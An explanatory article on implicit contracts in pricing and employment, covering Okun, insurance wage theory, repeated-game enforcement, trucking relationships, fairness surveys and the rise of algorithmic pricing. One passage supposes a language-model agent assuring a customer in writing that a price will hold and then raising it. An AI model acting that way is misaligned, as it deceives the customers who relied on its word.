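# Automated pricing and unwritten agreements with customers and workers

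## What is an implicit contract, and where does software now set the terms?

On the morning after a snowstorm, dozens of people want shovels from a hardware store. The owner could add a few dollars to the price and still sell every one, but she leaves it unchanged, sells out by noon and turns the latecomers away. She makes less money that morning but may make more over the year, since the same people buy their paint and nails from her, and most people surveyed about such a case call the price increase unfair.

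Economists would say the store and its customers have an implicit contract, an understanding about future prices, pay or treatment that both sides rely on but have not written down. Employers and workers have them too. A firm that holds pay steady when jobs are scarce hopes its staff will stay when jobs are plentiful. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s while trying to explain why wages and many prices barely moved as demand fell. The idea has a new use now that firms let software set prices, shifts and pay. The software can react to every small change in demand and may have no record of what customers and workers have come to expect.

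### Implicit, relational and written contracts

A related term, "relational contract", means an agreement that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship, not because a court would enforce it. "Implicit" describes an agreement's form and "relational" describes why the two sides keep it, so the terms overlap but aren't identical. For example, a written promise of a bonus "at the manager's discretion" is relational but not implicit, because it is on paper but only the relationship makes the manager pay. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) treats implicit contracts as one type of relational contract. It also cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1985 complaint that labor economists had widely adopted the phrase "implicit contract" without defining it well. The complaint still has some force, because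 when nothing is on paper, two sides can honestly disagree about what they agreed, and an outsider has to infer the terms from how people behaved and what they expected.

A court can compensate someone who loses money when an enforceable contract is broken. Suppose a timber merchant promises a builder a load at $500, then sells it to another buyer for $600. A court will normally award the builder the loss, which is $100 if replacement timber costs $600. The award cancels the merchant's gain, so breaking the promise is no longer worthwhile. In a one-off sale, such as an umbrella to a tourist, neither side expects anything of the other once the money has changed hands. The shovel buyers are between these two cases. They have no contract claim against a store that raises its price, but they have relied on it not to. Taking advantage of them contrary to that reliance is a breach in the sense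 used here, whether or not it breaks any law. Much employment is also between the two cases. In the United States the default is employment "at will", which either side can end without owing damages.

### Okun's invisible handshake

In *Inflation*, the economist Arthur Okun (1975) sought to explain why American prices kept rising through the recessions of the 1970s by dividing markets into two kinds. In an auction market, such as those for soybeans, cotton and company shares, an impersonal mechanism sets the price that balances supply and demand. In a customer market, the seller sets the price and tries to keep buyers coming back. Haircuts and restaurant meals are sold this way because grading and standardizing them for auction would cost too much.

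A seller in a customer market holds back from raising prices because comparing offers takes buyers time and effort. Okun's example was a city with many small hotels, where one more occupied room costs the owner next to nothing. If every traveler compared all the hotels before each visit, owners would cut rates in slack weeks and raise them in busy ones until the rooms filled. But a guest who stayed last month and liked the terms will come back without looking elsewhere if she believes they haven't changed. Okun compared information about rivals' offers to a card she could buy at a nontrivial price. The card is worth little to her while her usual hotel keeps its terms, but an increase gives her a reason to buy it, and she may then find something better. An innkeeper who expects any increase to send a batch of regulars looking elsewhere will leave the rate alone, even when demand rises.

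Few customers leave immediately after a price increase, but more leave as word spreads. A firm that maximizes this quarter's profit will therefore charge more than one that maximizes profit over ten years, and in any one busy quarter the patient firm will look as if it is giving up profit.

Buyer and seller both gain by staying together, and any price within some range leaves both better off than parting. They need a rule for dividing that gain which neither will resent, and Okun thought the usual one was cost plus a customary markup. A supplier can tell a customer that more expensive materials forced the price up but, Okun observed, cannot announce that strong demand now allows him to take a larger share. Pass-through, the share of a change in cost or demand that appears in the price, should therefore be high for costs and low for demand. Okun expected falls in cost to come through as readily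 as rises. In a boom, firms let order books lengthen or ration their regular customers rather than raise prices much. Both sides kept to this bargain in steel. In weak markets, imported steel could sell for at least 10 percent less than the identical domestic product, yet many buyers stayed with the domestic mills. In tight markets, those buyers got their usual supplies at less than the import price.

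Okun called such commitments the "invisible handshake", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand. His main evidence in *The Invisible Handshake and the Inflationary Process* (Okun, 1980) was a contrast from the recession of 1974–75. Between May 1974 and March 1975, the prices of industrial raw materials, which mostly trade on organized exchanges, fell by 15 percent on average, while producers' prices for finished consumer goods, excluding food and fuel, rose by 10 percent. He argued that both groups of sellers faced weak demand and had much the same information, so the difference had to come from how they set prices.

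That is suggestive, but hardly a controlled test. Raw materials and finished goods differ in more than how they are sold. Wages, for example, make up much of the cost of finished goods and can keep rising while metals get cheaper. Okun had said in 1975 that his sketch carried "no empirical flesh". He did consider rival explanations, such as the expense of printing new price lists, which he thought could delay a change by days or weeks but not by years. Other economists had tied sticky prices to industries with few sellers. Okun accepted the correlation but denied that only those industries had sticky prices.

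His best evidence on wages was anecdotal. In 1970–71 he talked with small-business owners, one of whom had raised pay by 7 percent even though he had lost sales and profits and cut staff. The owner faced no union, needed no recruits and was not worried about people quitting. He said that he did not "take advantage" of his workers while he had the upper hand, and that he counted on them to remember it when the job market tightened.

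### The employer as insurer

Martin Baily and Costas Azariadis explained steady wages differently. Azariadis told Fahn and colleagues that he had spent the spring and summer of 1972 trying to work out how the labor market differed from a spot market, in which people trade on the day at the day's price. He concluded that a firm is also a kind of financial intermediary for workers who cannot otherwise borrow, lend or buy insurance.

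Azariadis and Stiglitz (1983), in *Implicit Contracts and Fixed Price Equilibria*, set out the bookkeeping. Imagine that the firm has a production department, which credits each worker with the extra revenue that her labor brings in, and an insurance department, which takes a premium from her in good times and pays her an indemnity in bad ones. Her wage is the sum:

wage = value of her work + net insurance payment

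Take two kinds of year, equally likely. In a good year an hour of her work brings in $32 and in a bad year $18, an average of $25. On a spot market her wage would swing between those figures. Suppose that she dislikes risk, and that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her pay, a standard assumption. Then an even gamble between $32 and $18 is worth exactly as much to her as a certain $24 (the square root of 32 × 18). The firm, which can spread its risks, cares only about the average. Any fixed wage between $24 and $25 therefore leaves both of them better off. At $24.50 the accounts look like this:

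| Per hour | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of her work | $32.00 | $18.00 | $25.00 |
| Wage | $24.50 | $24.50 | $24.50 |
| Net insurance payment to her | −$7.50 | +$6.50 | −$0.50 |

The firm earns 50 cents an hour on average for carrying the risk. An outside insurer could not easily sell her the same protection, because it knows less than her employer about her income and whether she has work.

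The table also shows when each side could gain by breaking the agreement. In a bad year the firm pays $24.50 for work worth $18, and could save $6.50 an hour by cutting the wage or hiring someone new. In a good year the worker could leave for a job paying $32. Azariadis and Stiglitz point out that because the terms are unwritten, the injured side may have no legal recourse, so the agreement must either be self-enforcing or rest on reputation.

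The insurance theory easily explains why wages stay steady in a recession, but it explains layoffs badly. Once pay no longer tracks the value of work, a steady wage gives the firm no reason to dismiss anyone, and in the simplest versions of the model everyone works shorter hours instead. One revision adds unemployment benefits, which let the firm shift part of the insurance bill to the state by laying people off. Stiglitz was persuaded at first, but in *Theories of Wage Rigidity* (1984) he argued that implicit contract theory does not convincingly explain the kind of wage rigidity that goes with cyclical unemployment. Okun's less formal explanation was that layoffs leave the firm blameless, because an employer who is not using a worker cannot be taking advantage of him. The dispute is about what causes unemployment, but in both accounts some employers hold pay steady at a cost to themselves,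 and workers come to count on it.

### The systems that now set prices, hours and pay

The simplest system is a repricing rule, a fixed instruction that a person writes and a computer carries out, such as "match the cheapest rival within ten miles" or "charge cost plus 30 percent." These rules don't inherently conflict with implicit contracts. A cost-plus rule, for example, sets prices the way Okun described in customer markets, but faster.

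Dynamic pricing changes a price for everyone as demand, supply or time changes. The taxi-hailing company Uber moved from crude to elaborate versions of it within a decade. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this history from the company's own posts. In Uber's first years, staff raised fares by hand on holidays and in bad weather. Around 2012 an algorithm began setting fares using live data on rides, locations and drivers, and after 2015 Uber added machine-learning models that forecast demand. Such a system is designed to change prices with demand, which Okun's innkeeper avoided doing.

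Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about people to set different prices for them. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Urges Continued Research Into 'Surveillance Pricing'*, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in January 2025 that this data can include a shopper's location, demographics, purchase history and even mouse movements on a web page. Differences between two people's prices do not by themselves prove personalization. A ride can cost more in one neighborhood than in the next because drivers are scarcer there, and an insurer's costs depend on whom it insures. Okun thought that a firm that discriminated among its regular customers would destroy its relationship with them, though presumably only if they found out.

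Algorithmic scheduling assigns workers shifts based on demand forecasts, often at short notice. It can remove the insurance shown in the table without changing the hourly wage. A worker on $24.50 an hour earns $980 in a 40-hour week. If the software gives her 30 hours in a slack week, she earns $735 and again bears the risk that the firm used to carry. Algorithmic pay goes further by letting software set the rate itself, job by job or hour by hour, using data about the task, the market or the worker.

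The newest software to set terms is the language-model agent, a program built on the kind of model that runs a chatbot, with access to tools such as email, a price list or a bank account. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary words, such as running a shop at a profit, and it plans and acts over many steps. Unlike a pricing program, which only outputs a number, an agent can create an unwritten agreement as well as break it, for instance by assuring a customer in writing that a price will hold and then raising it the following week.

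The term "optimizing agent" covers any system, from a pricing program to a language-model agent, that chooses its actions to raise a stated measure such as profit. It excludes fixed repricing rules.

### How far the software has spread

The broadest figures concern "AI pricing", in which machine-learning models adjust prices using detailed and often live data. The category combines dynamic and personalized pricing without separating them. Adams and colleagues had no direct record of which firms use AI pricing, so they counted job advertisements, using a source that covers nearly all online postings in the United States from 2010 to early 2024. They classed an advertisement as an AI pricing job if the employer asked for AI skills and used the word "pricing". About 24,000 of some 2.7 million pricing jobs met this test. The share rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to a peak of 1.61 percent in 2021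 and was 1.34 percent in early 2024. From 2016 on, it was highest in transportation, at over 2.5 percent, followed by the information industry at 2.2 percent, and it was lower in construction, wholesale trade and health care. Large and productive firms were the most likely to advertise AI pricing jobs.

A later count in the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) put the share at 3 percent for 2025. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the later description of AI skills includes cloud computing and the earlier list does not.

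Either way, these are shares of job advertisements, and the share of prices that software sets could be far larger. A firm that buys its pricing software from a vendor need not hire anyone, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, and small firms are especially likely to buy. The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) counted more than 60 companies offering algorithmic pricing services in Canada alone. The measure can also mislead about who is doing the pricing. The consultancy Deloitte heads the list of advertisers that the Kansas City Fed (2026) published, and some of its hires presumably work on clients' prices. Surveys of firms' plans point to faster growth, though such plans often slip. *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing' as Bank of England warns* (Sledge, 2026) reports that about a third of firms told the Bank of England they planned to bring in demand-based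 pricing tools within a year, up from roughly a fifth the year before.

One early result suggests that the software weakens the pattern Okun described. When the US central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, demand cools, but prices in a customer market should hardly respond. The San Francisco Fed economists compared industries over 2010–2019 and found that prices fell further after these surprise increases where AI pricing jobs were more common. The effect was small. After a surprise rise of one percentage point, prices fell an extra 0.17 percent over two years in an industry whose AI pricing share was one standard deviation above average. Industries that hire such staff may have had more flexible prices to begin with.

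Job advertisements for pricing staff are no guide to scheduling, pay or language-model agents. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued on August 19, says that the extent of personalized pricing's current use "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. This is partly because shoppers normally see only their own price and have nothing to compare it with. According to the statement, people who look at a shelf or a product page reasonably expect the price that anyone else would see there at that moment, and they rely on that expectation when deciding where to shop and whether to compare prices. This is very close to an implicit contract. The FTC says that Congress has given it no power to ban personalized pricing outright. It proposes instead to treat the practice as probably unfair or deceptive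 where customers expect a common price and the seller does not clearly disclose the personalization, its basis and the types of data used. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), the commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to none and gave the public until September 25 to comment.

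## What keeps a promise that no court enforces?

Customers and workers who cannot sue can still leave, buy less or work less hard. Economists study this threat as a repeated game, in which the same two sides face the same choice repeatedly, can react to what happened before, and compare a gain today with a loss later. Clive Bull (1987), Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson (1989) and Jonathan Levin (2003) worked out when the threat is strong enough to hold an employer and a worker to an unwritten deal. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994) added written contracts to the analysis.

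### The condition

Suppose a heating-oil dealer's regular customers understand that he won't exploit a shortage. His yearly profit from them, in thousands of dollars, is r = 10 while they trust him, and would be n = 6 if they stopped trusting him and compared prices before every delivery. One January the other dealers run out of oil, and he could make a one-time extra profit of g = 20, called the temptation, by charging whatever cold households will pay.

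The discount factor δ measures how much he cares about later years. It is the value to him today of a dollar of next year's profit, and it reflects both his impatience and the chance that the relationship will end for an unrelated reason. If a certain dollar next year is worth 95 cents to him now, and there is a 95 percent chance that these customers will still be heating with oil, δ is about 0.9.

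If he keeps his promise, his profits are worth

r + δr + δ²r + … = r/(1−δ) = 100

If he breaks it and the customers never trust him again, they are worth

(r + g) + δn + δ²n + … = r + g + δn/(1−δ) = 30 + 54 = 84

So he keeps it. Rearranging the two lines gives the general condition:

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × (r − n)

The right-hand side is the relationship value, the discounted future profit he loses if his customers end or downgrade the relationship. Here it is 9 × 4 = 36, more than the 20 he could gain by cheating. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, write the same condition with an interest rate, so that the dealer stays honest as long as he discounts the future at less than (r − n)/g, or 20 percent a year. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent.

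A change in any one of the terms can tip the balance:

| Case | Temptation | Relationship value | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 | 36 | Kept |
| Worse shortage (g = 40) | 40 | 36 | Broken |
| Lost trust costs him less (n = 8) | 20 | 18 | Broken |
| Less weight on the future (δ = 0.8) | 20 | 16 | Broken |

Customers' memories matter too. If they forgave him after five years, a breach would cost him only 14.7 and he would take the 20.

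Shortages vary in severity, and the condition has to hold even in the worst one. Suppose the dealer could gain 50 by raising prices during a once-in-a-generation freeze. A promise never to raise prices would fail, but a weaker promise might survive. Gibbons and Henderson describe agreements in which the two sides cooperate fully in ordinary times and partially when the temptation is greatest. If customers would tolerate an increase that brings in 20 of the 50, the remaining temptation would be 30, which is less than 36.

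The customers can cheat as well. Suppose that in a mild winter a discounter offers them cheap oil. Switching would save them 10 at once and cost them only 4 in future benefits from their usual dealer, so they would switch. But the dealer's future benefits exceed his own temptation to cheat by 16, so he can afford to offer customers who stay future discounts worth 6. This raises their stake to 10 and lowers his to 30, and neither side now gains by cheating. MacLeod and Malcomson proved the general result, which Fahn and colleagues call one of the most fruitful in the field. When the two sides can make such payments, their separate conditions merge into a single requirement that the total value of the relationship cover the total temptation to cheat. Here the total value is 40 and the total temptation is 30. Whether the agreement can last therefore doesn't depend on how the two sides split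 the gain from staying together.

Levin showed that the injured side can punish cheating without leaving. The customers could keep buying from a dealer who had cheated them but insist on terms that leave him only 6 a year. This deters him as well as a boycott would and preserves the gains from trade. Many of the earlier results also held in Levin's model when the employer could not see how hard the worker was trying.

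Improving written contracts can weaken unwritten promises, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found. If a new standard contract let the dealer make 8 a year even from customers who distrusted him, the value of the relationship would fall from 36 to 18, and the promise would no longer hold. This happens because the two sides would fall back on the written contract after a breach, which softens the punishment for breaking the promise. If they would part company instead, a formal measure of performance helps, because it makes the relationship more valuable without softening the punishment.

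### A price with something to lose

A firm that earns nothing extra from its regular customers has a relationship value of zero. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that this is a serious problem in a competitive market. They wrote about product quality but meant the argument to cover promises of all kinds. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty, that no court will help, and that every customer learns of any cheating, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them forever. Even this punishment fails to deter cheating if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because the future sales the firm gives up would have earned it nothing.

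Suppose that a can of durable paint costs $20 to make and an inferior can that looks the same costs $11. A firm that sells the bad paint as good gains $9 a can once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of $1 a can in every later period is also worth $9 today. The price must be at least $21 to keep the firm honest, and at $20 buyers should expect the bad paint. The extra dollar is Klein and Leffler's price premium. If buyers took two periods to find out, the firm could cheat twice before losing them, and the premium would have to rise to $2.11. A firm may also increase its output when it cheats, which requires a larger premium. But Klein and Leffler found that some premium can keep a firm honest unless the extra output is very large. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, it would have to be more than 20 times what an honest firm would make.

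The premium ought to attract new firms until competition removes it. Klein and Leffler answered that firms compete by spending on things they could not resell if they lost their customers, such as advertising. A firm may then earn only a normal return on its total investment and still have a great deal to lose. The basic idea goes back to Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals that customers had to trust them with.

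Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to labor in 1984. In their model, an employer pays more than workers could get elsewhere, so a worker fired for slacking ends up worse off. Lorne Carmichael pointed out a gap in such theories. Once today's high wage has been paid, the worker is motivated only by the high wages she expects later, which an employer without a binding contract might not pay. MacLeod and Malcomson filled this gap by requiring the relationship to enforce the employer's promise too. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall did the same for wage insurance in 1988. A firm that cuts pay in a slump gives up the chance to pay less than the market wage in the next boom.

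It follows that competition, which usually protects customers, can weaken unwritten agreements by reducing the profit a firm stands to lose or by making a lost partner easy to replace. There is some evidence of both. According to Fahn and colleagues, Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria's study of coffee mills in Rwanda found fewer and less productive relational contracts where more mills competed. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff studied Vietnamese firms in 1995–97, when suppliers who let a buyer pay late had to rely on the buyer's good faith. Suppliers gave more credit where there were fewer similar suppliers within a kilometer, which would have made it hard for a buyer who defaulted to find another.

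### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

The arithmetic assumes that both sides can recognize a breach. Gibbons and Henderson distinguish credibility, which is whether the other side should believe a promise, from clarity, which is whether it understands the promise. To take part in an agreement, a worker has to know how her employer could cheat her, how much he would gain by it and what she would get if everyone kept the agreement, as well as her own job. If the agreement works well, she may never see any cheating, so she has to infer much of this.

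Lincoln Electric, an American maker of arc welders, paid its workers by the piece and added a bonus at management's discretion. Over several decades, the average bonus about equaled a worker's piece-rate earnings. The bonus pool took roughly half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, though no formula set it. Then Lincoln expanded abroad and lost so much money there that the whole company made a loss, while its Cleveland plant had record earnings. Lincoln had never had to decide whether the Cleveland workers' bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the company's, because for decades the two had been the same. It decided in favor of the Cleveland workers and borrowed money to pay them.

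A similar surprise ended badly at the investment bank CS First Boston after the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control. For two years the whole industry did poorly and bonuses were low everywhere. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals, and the Swiss paid bonuses that were higher than in the previous years but lower than at other banks. The bankers thought the rule was to match the market, while the Swiss thought it was to pay for performance. Each side could believe that it was honoring the agreement and the other was breaking it, and many prominent bankers left.

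Gibbons and Henderson do not claim to know what happened. Perhaps there was a misunderstanding, or perhaps top bankers had become too expensive and Credit Suisse knowingly broke its promise. The oil dealer's customers could face the same uncertainty, because "he never raises prices in a shortage" and "he never raises his markup in a shortage" describe identical behavior until the wholesale price jumps.

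Even a clear promise can be hard to police if only one side knows the facts. Workers can't tell whether a firm skipped a bonus because it was short of cash or out of greed. Jin Li and Niko Matouschek worked out the best agreement for this case. The workers put up with a missed bonus but gradually reduce their effort as the misses accumulate, while the bonus the firm owes them grows. When the firm pays, effort recovers. An outsider who saw only the bad stretch might think the relationship was failing, although both sides were keeping to their agreement.

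### Cooperation with and without a future

Laboratory and field studies mostly agree with the direction of the condition. Pedro Dal Bó had people play repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. They cooperated more when he raised the chance of another round, which works like raising δ. Governments' treatment of foreign oil companies shows the effect of temptation. Sergei Guriev and colleagues examined 161 countries between 1960 and 2006 and found 98 seizures of foreign-owned oil assets, in 42 countries. Gibbons and Henderson report that, within a given country, seizures were more likely when oil was expensive and political institutions were weak. A government with a mine or a well on its territory faces the same trade-off as a shop with regular customers, though their situations are very different.

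Showing that the relationship itself causes the good behavior is harder, because nobody observes what the same two parties would have done without it. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied what happened when political unrest in Kenya disrupted flower exports without warning. If exporters ship according to the value of each relationship, a sudden shock should reveal which buyers they most want to keep. The volume of trade that survived the shock was highest in relationships of intermediate age and lower in new and old ones. The basic condition alone cannot explain this pattern, so Macchiavello and Morjaria extended it by letting the two sides learn about each other, which changes the need to prove oneself as a relationship matures.

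Some people keep their promises even when they have no future dealings to protect. George Akerlof suggested in 1982 that an employer who pays above the going rate is giving workers a kind of gift, which they repay with effort. Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl reported a test of this idea in a laboratory labor market in 1993. Benjamin (2006) explains in *Fairness and Efficiency* that markets of this type have no enforceable contracts and match people anonymously and at random, so no one can build a reputation. Selfish participants would not trade, because a worker who already has the wage gains nothing by working. Yet people did trade, and Benjamin attributes this to a taste for fair exchange.

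Benjamin also worked out how far a concern for fairness can replace a contract. In his model, a worker compares the deal with a reference transaction, such as the going rate or last year's terms, and chooses her effort so that she and the firm gain equally relative to it. A higher wage therefore brings more effort. The firm cares only about profit, but it shares in every improvement, so it chooses the wage that achieves all the possible gains from trade, as a contract could. With some reference transactions, though, every deal she would regard as fair could leave the firm worse off than not hiring her, so it may never make an offer.

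Gift exchange may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Uri Gneezy and John List raised the pay of people they had hired for real short-term jobs. The workers put in more effort at first, but the increase soon faded.

In a market experiment that Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr published in 2004, both fairness and the prospect of future trade could give people a reason to keep their promises. Participants acting as firms could make offers to particular workers whose past behavior they knew. When nobody enforced the effort that a worker had agreed to, most trade moved into lasting private pairings. These firms shared their gains generously and punished low effort by not renewing the worker's contract. When the experimenters enforced effort, most people traded once and didn't care with whom. Steffen Altmann and colleagues found lasting pairings again in 2014, but some people who wanted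 work at the going wage could not get it, because firms paid more than they had to and kept the workers they trusted.

People cooperated in these laboratory markets even though everyone knew in advance when the markets would end. This is puzzling because selfish players should cheat in the last round, when they have no future dealings to protect. Expecting that, they should also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. David Kreps and colleagues offered one explanation in 1982. If players merely suspect that some others are not purely selfish, even a selfish player benefits from behaving well until near the end. The presence of fair-minded people may therefore lead selfish people to trade honestly too.

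### Trucking companies and their regular customers

Researchers can study the condition closely in a real market, American trucking, because software records almost every temptation and response. About 80 percent of full truckloads travel under long-term arrangements between a shipper, which has goods to move, and a carrier, which moves them. A contract sets the rate for each load on a route but doesn't oblige the carrier to accept any. When spot market rates rise above the contract rate, a carrier can turn down its regular customer and drive for someone else, and the customer cannot sue.

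The customer can retaliate, though. Each shipper ranks its carriers for a route, and the software offers every load to the top carrier first, then works down the list. A carrier that rejects too many loads may lose its place. Harris and Nguyen (2023), in *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry*, analyzed 1.07 million loads from September 2015 to August 2019. The top carrier accepted 71 percent. In January 2018, when spot rates averaged 20 percent above contract rates, carriers rejected many more loads than usual but still accepted the majority. More than 95 percent of the carriers that lost the top place on a route never regained it during the four years.

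Harris and Nguyen tested whether carriers kept their word because they expected future business, by studying how they behaved once that prospect was gone. Shippers periodically put their routes out to tender, and carriers learn the result four or five weeks before the new contracts begin, so a losing carrier works those weeks with no future on the route. The study used only tenders in which a shipper put out at least 30 routes at once, since poor service on one route is unlikely to have triggered them. By the final week, losing carriers were 17 percentage points less likely to accept a load. Winning carriers also became less likely to accept loads, though by a smaller amount, apparently because the shipper would start afresh with the new contract. Simple goodwill does not easily explain these declines, since it should not depend on the date.

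Carriers were also more reliable where they had more business to lose. Doubling the volume on a route raised the acceptance rate by 6.2 percentage points among large carriers with their own trucks, 2.0 points among brokers, who hire other firms' trucks, and 1.3 points among small carriers. Harris and Nguyen found no sign that shippers punished small carriers for rejecting loads. They think shippers were learning which of those carriers suited them while the carriers rearranged their routes. The threat of termination therefore explains carriers' reliability in only part of the market.

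Rejecting the first load shortened a large carrier's expected relationship from 63.5 loads to 58.5. At an average of $1,129 a load, this costs up to $5,645 in revenue, which Harris and Nguyen reasonably call economically large. But the condition compares profits, and by their account trucking margins are around 2.5 to 6 percent, so five average loads earn only about $140 to $340. A spot rate 20 percent higher is worth about $226 on a single load. On these rough figures, the temptation at the peak was about as large as the value of the relationship, which is consistent with carriers rejecting more loads but continuing to provide service.

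Shippers were also tempted when spot rates were low, since they could have skipped their regular carriers and hired cheaper trucks. But the number of loads they offered their top carriers did not fall. Industry experts told Harris and Nguyen that such switching was very rare. One likely reason is that most shippers are manufacturers or retailers who leave daily shipping decisions to software, which follows the ranking of carriers.

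Okun's small-business owner hoped that workers would remember his restraint once the job market tightened. Carriers in this market do not seem to reward such restraint. Angi Acocella and colleagues used the same records and found that carriers did not accept more loads in an upturn from shippers who had kept rates high in the previous downturn. The temptation to leave was greater during the pandemic surge in demand. According to FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?*, research covering that period found that high outside prices drew carriers away from long-standing customers. Relationships held carriers back from small temptations more reliably than from large ones, as the condition predicts.

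### Many agreements can hold, including bad ones

Many different agreements can meet the condition and last, but distrust can last too. Suppose the oil dealer's customers expect him to exploit every shortage. They compare prices before each delivery, so he makes 6 a year however he behaves. He then has nothing to lose by charging all he can in the next shortage, which confirms what they expected. Each side is responding sensibly to the other, and neither can end the distrust alone. Trust could therefore last in one town and distrust in another, even if their dealers and customers were identical.

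This makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain both loyalty and its absence. Most work on relational contracts assumes that people find the agreement with the largest total gain, and Fahn and colleagues note that classic papers do so without explaining how people get there. David Miller and Joel Watson tried to explain this by modeling the bargaining itself. In their model, the two sides discuss the relationship at the start of every period, and what would happen if the talks failed affects the deal they reach. Their model yields a single prediction, but that prediction depends on each side's bargaining power, which outsiders can rarely measure.

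A second objection is that the punishment may not be believable. After a breach, the dealer and his customers would both gain by making up. If he expects them to forgive him, the threat of lasting distrust won't deter him. Levin's answer was the kind of punishment described above, in which trade continues on terms that favor the victim, who then has no reason to forgive quickly. David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti doubt that the strict form of the requirement that punishments be believable matches how people think and act.

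A cheat may also find new partners who have not heard about him. Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray studied markets, such as those in parts of rural India, where finding someone new is easy and histories are hard to check. If a new relationship were as good as the old one from the first day, nobody would have a reason to stay honest. Their solution is a norm of starting small, in which lenders give every newcomer a tiny loan and increase it only after repayment. This discourages default because a borrower who moves to a new lender has to start again with a tiny loan, even if that lender knows nothing about his past.

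Agreements that hold can also harm people outside them. A price-fixing cartel is a relational contract, since no court will enforce it and each member could make a quick profit by undercutting the rest. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that this temptation is greatest in a boom, when there are more sales to steal, so a cartel must accept lower markups then. Their evidence, from a range of industries and from price wars, was broadly consistent with this. Customers would see sellers keeping prices down in a boom, much as in Okun's customer market, but the sellers would be doing it to preserve the cartel rather than out of loyalty to customers.

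Tight-knit groups create a similar problem. New York's diamond dealers did business on a handshake in the 1980s, knowing that their club would expel anyone who broke a deal. Expulsion hurts more when life outside the group is worse, so a group can strengthen trust among its members by keeping its distance from everyone else. In Rwanda, mergers among coffee mills improved performance only when the buyer was foreign, perhaps because local owners' ties to their communities kept them from making changes.

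## What prices and wages do people consider fair?

The oil dealer and his customers could sustain many different promises, and nobody wrote down which one he made. People seem to rely on common standards of fairness to work out what was promised, and these standards are fairly specific.

### Answers from Toronto and Vancouver

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, looked for these standards by surveying the public. From May 1984 to July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen adults in Toronto and Vancouver, read them short stories about firms and asked them to rate each firm's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Each person heard at most five of these questions, and never both versions of a story that the researchers wanted to compare, so people could not adjust one answer to fit the other. The table combines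 the "unfair" and "very unfair" ratings.

| What the firm does | Respondents | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware store raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 107 | 82% |
| Grocer pays 30 cents more for lettuce and charges 30 cents more | 101 | 21% |
| Grocer raises the price of peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rises | 147 | 79% |
| Photocopying shop cuts its employee's wage from $9 to $7 because others now work for $7 | 98 | 83% |
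| Same shop pays $7 to a replacement after the employee leaves | 125 | 27% |
| Profitable company cuts wages by 5 percent when unemployment is high | 195 | 77% |
| Same company does so when it is losing money | 195 | 32% |
| Factory's cost of making a table falls by $20 and it keeps its price at $200 | 100 | 47% |
| Landlord adds $40 to the rent on learning that the tenant's new job is nearby | 157 | 91% |
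| Store auctions its last popular doll before Christmas | 101 | 74% |

Sympathy for the weaker side does not explain these answers. In another story, a landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant lives on a fixed income and would have to move. Of 151 people, 75 percent found that acceptable. People also did not object to every price increase or wage cut, since most accepted the higher lettuce price and the wage cut at the company that was losing money.

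Kahneman and his co-authors proposed a rule, called dual entitlement, that fits people's judgments of fairness. People judge a new price or wage against a reference transaction, which is the past or customary price or wage. Under this rule, customers and workers are entitled to the terms of the reference transaction, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit from it. The firm may make the other side worse off than usual to keep its profit from falling, but not to raise its profit above the usual level.

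When the store raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $20 after the storm, it makes $5 more than its usual profit and the buyer pays $5 more than the usual price, so the increase breaks the rule. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the increase would only have kept the store's profit at its usual level, which the rule allows. The rule also allows the store to keep charging $15 if the wholesale price falls by $5, because the store gains but no buyer pays more than before.

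Okun's cost-plus rule requires a firm to pass on savings as readily as cost increases, but respondents did not insist on this. They split almost evenly over whether it was fair for the factory to keep its whole $20 saving, and 79 percent found it acceptable for a factory that saved $40 on each table to cut the price by $20. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, less than a third of people said that fairness required a sole supplier to pass on a saving in full.

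The entitlement belongs to a person in a particular relationship and does not pass to that person's replacement. People thought it unfair for the photocopying shop to cut its employee's wage to $7 but acceptable to hire her successor at that wage. Many also applied different rules to new tenants and tenants renewing a lease. A worker can also lose the entitlement if the job changes. When a house painter moved into landscaping, where pay was lower, 63 percent thought it acceptable for him to cut his assistants' wages from $9 to $7. A firm with high turnover can therefore lower its pay substantially without doing anything most people would call unfair.

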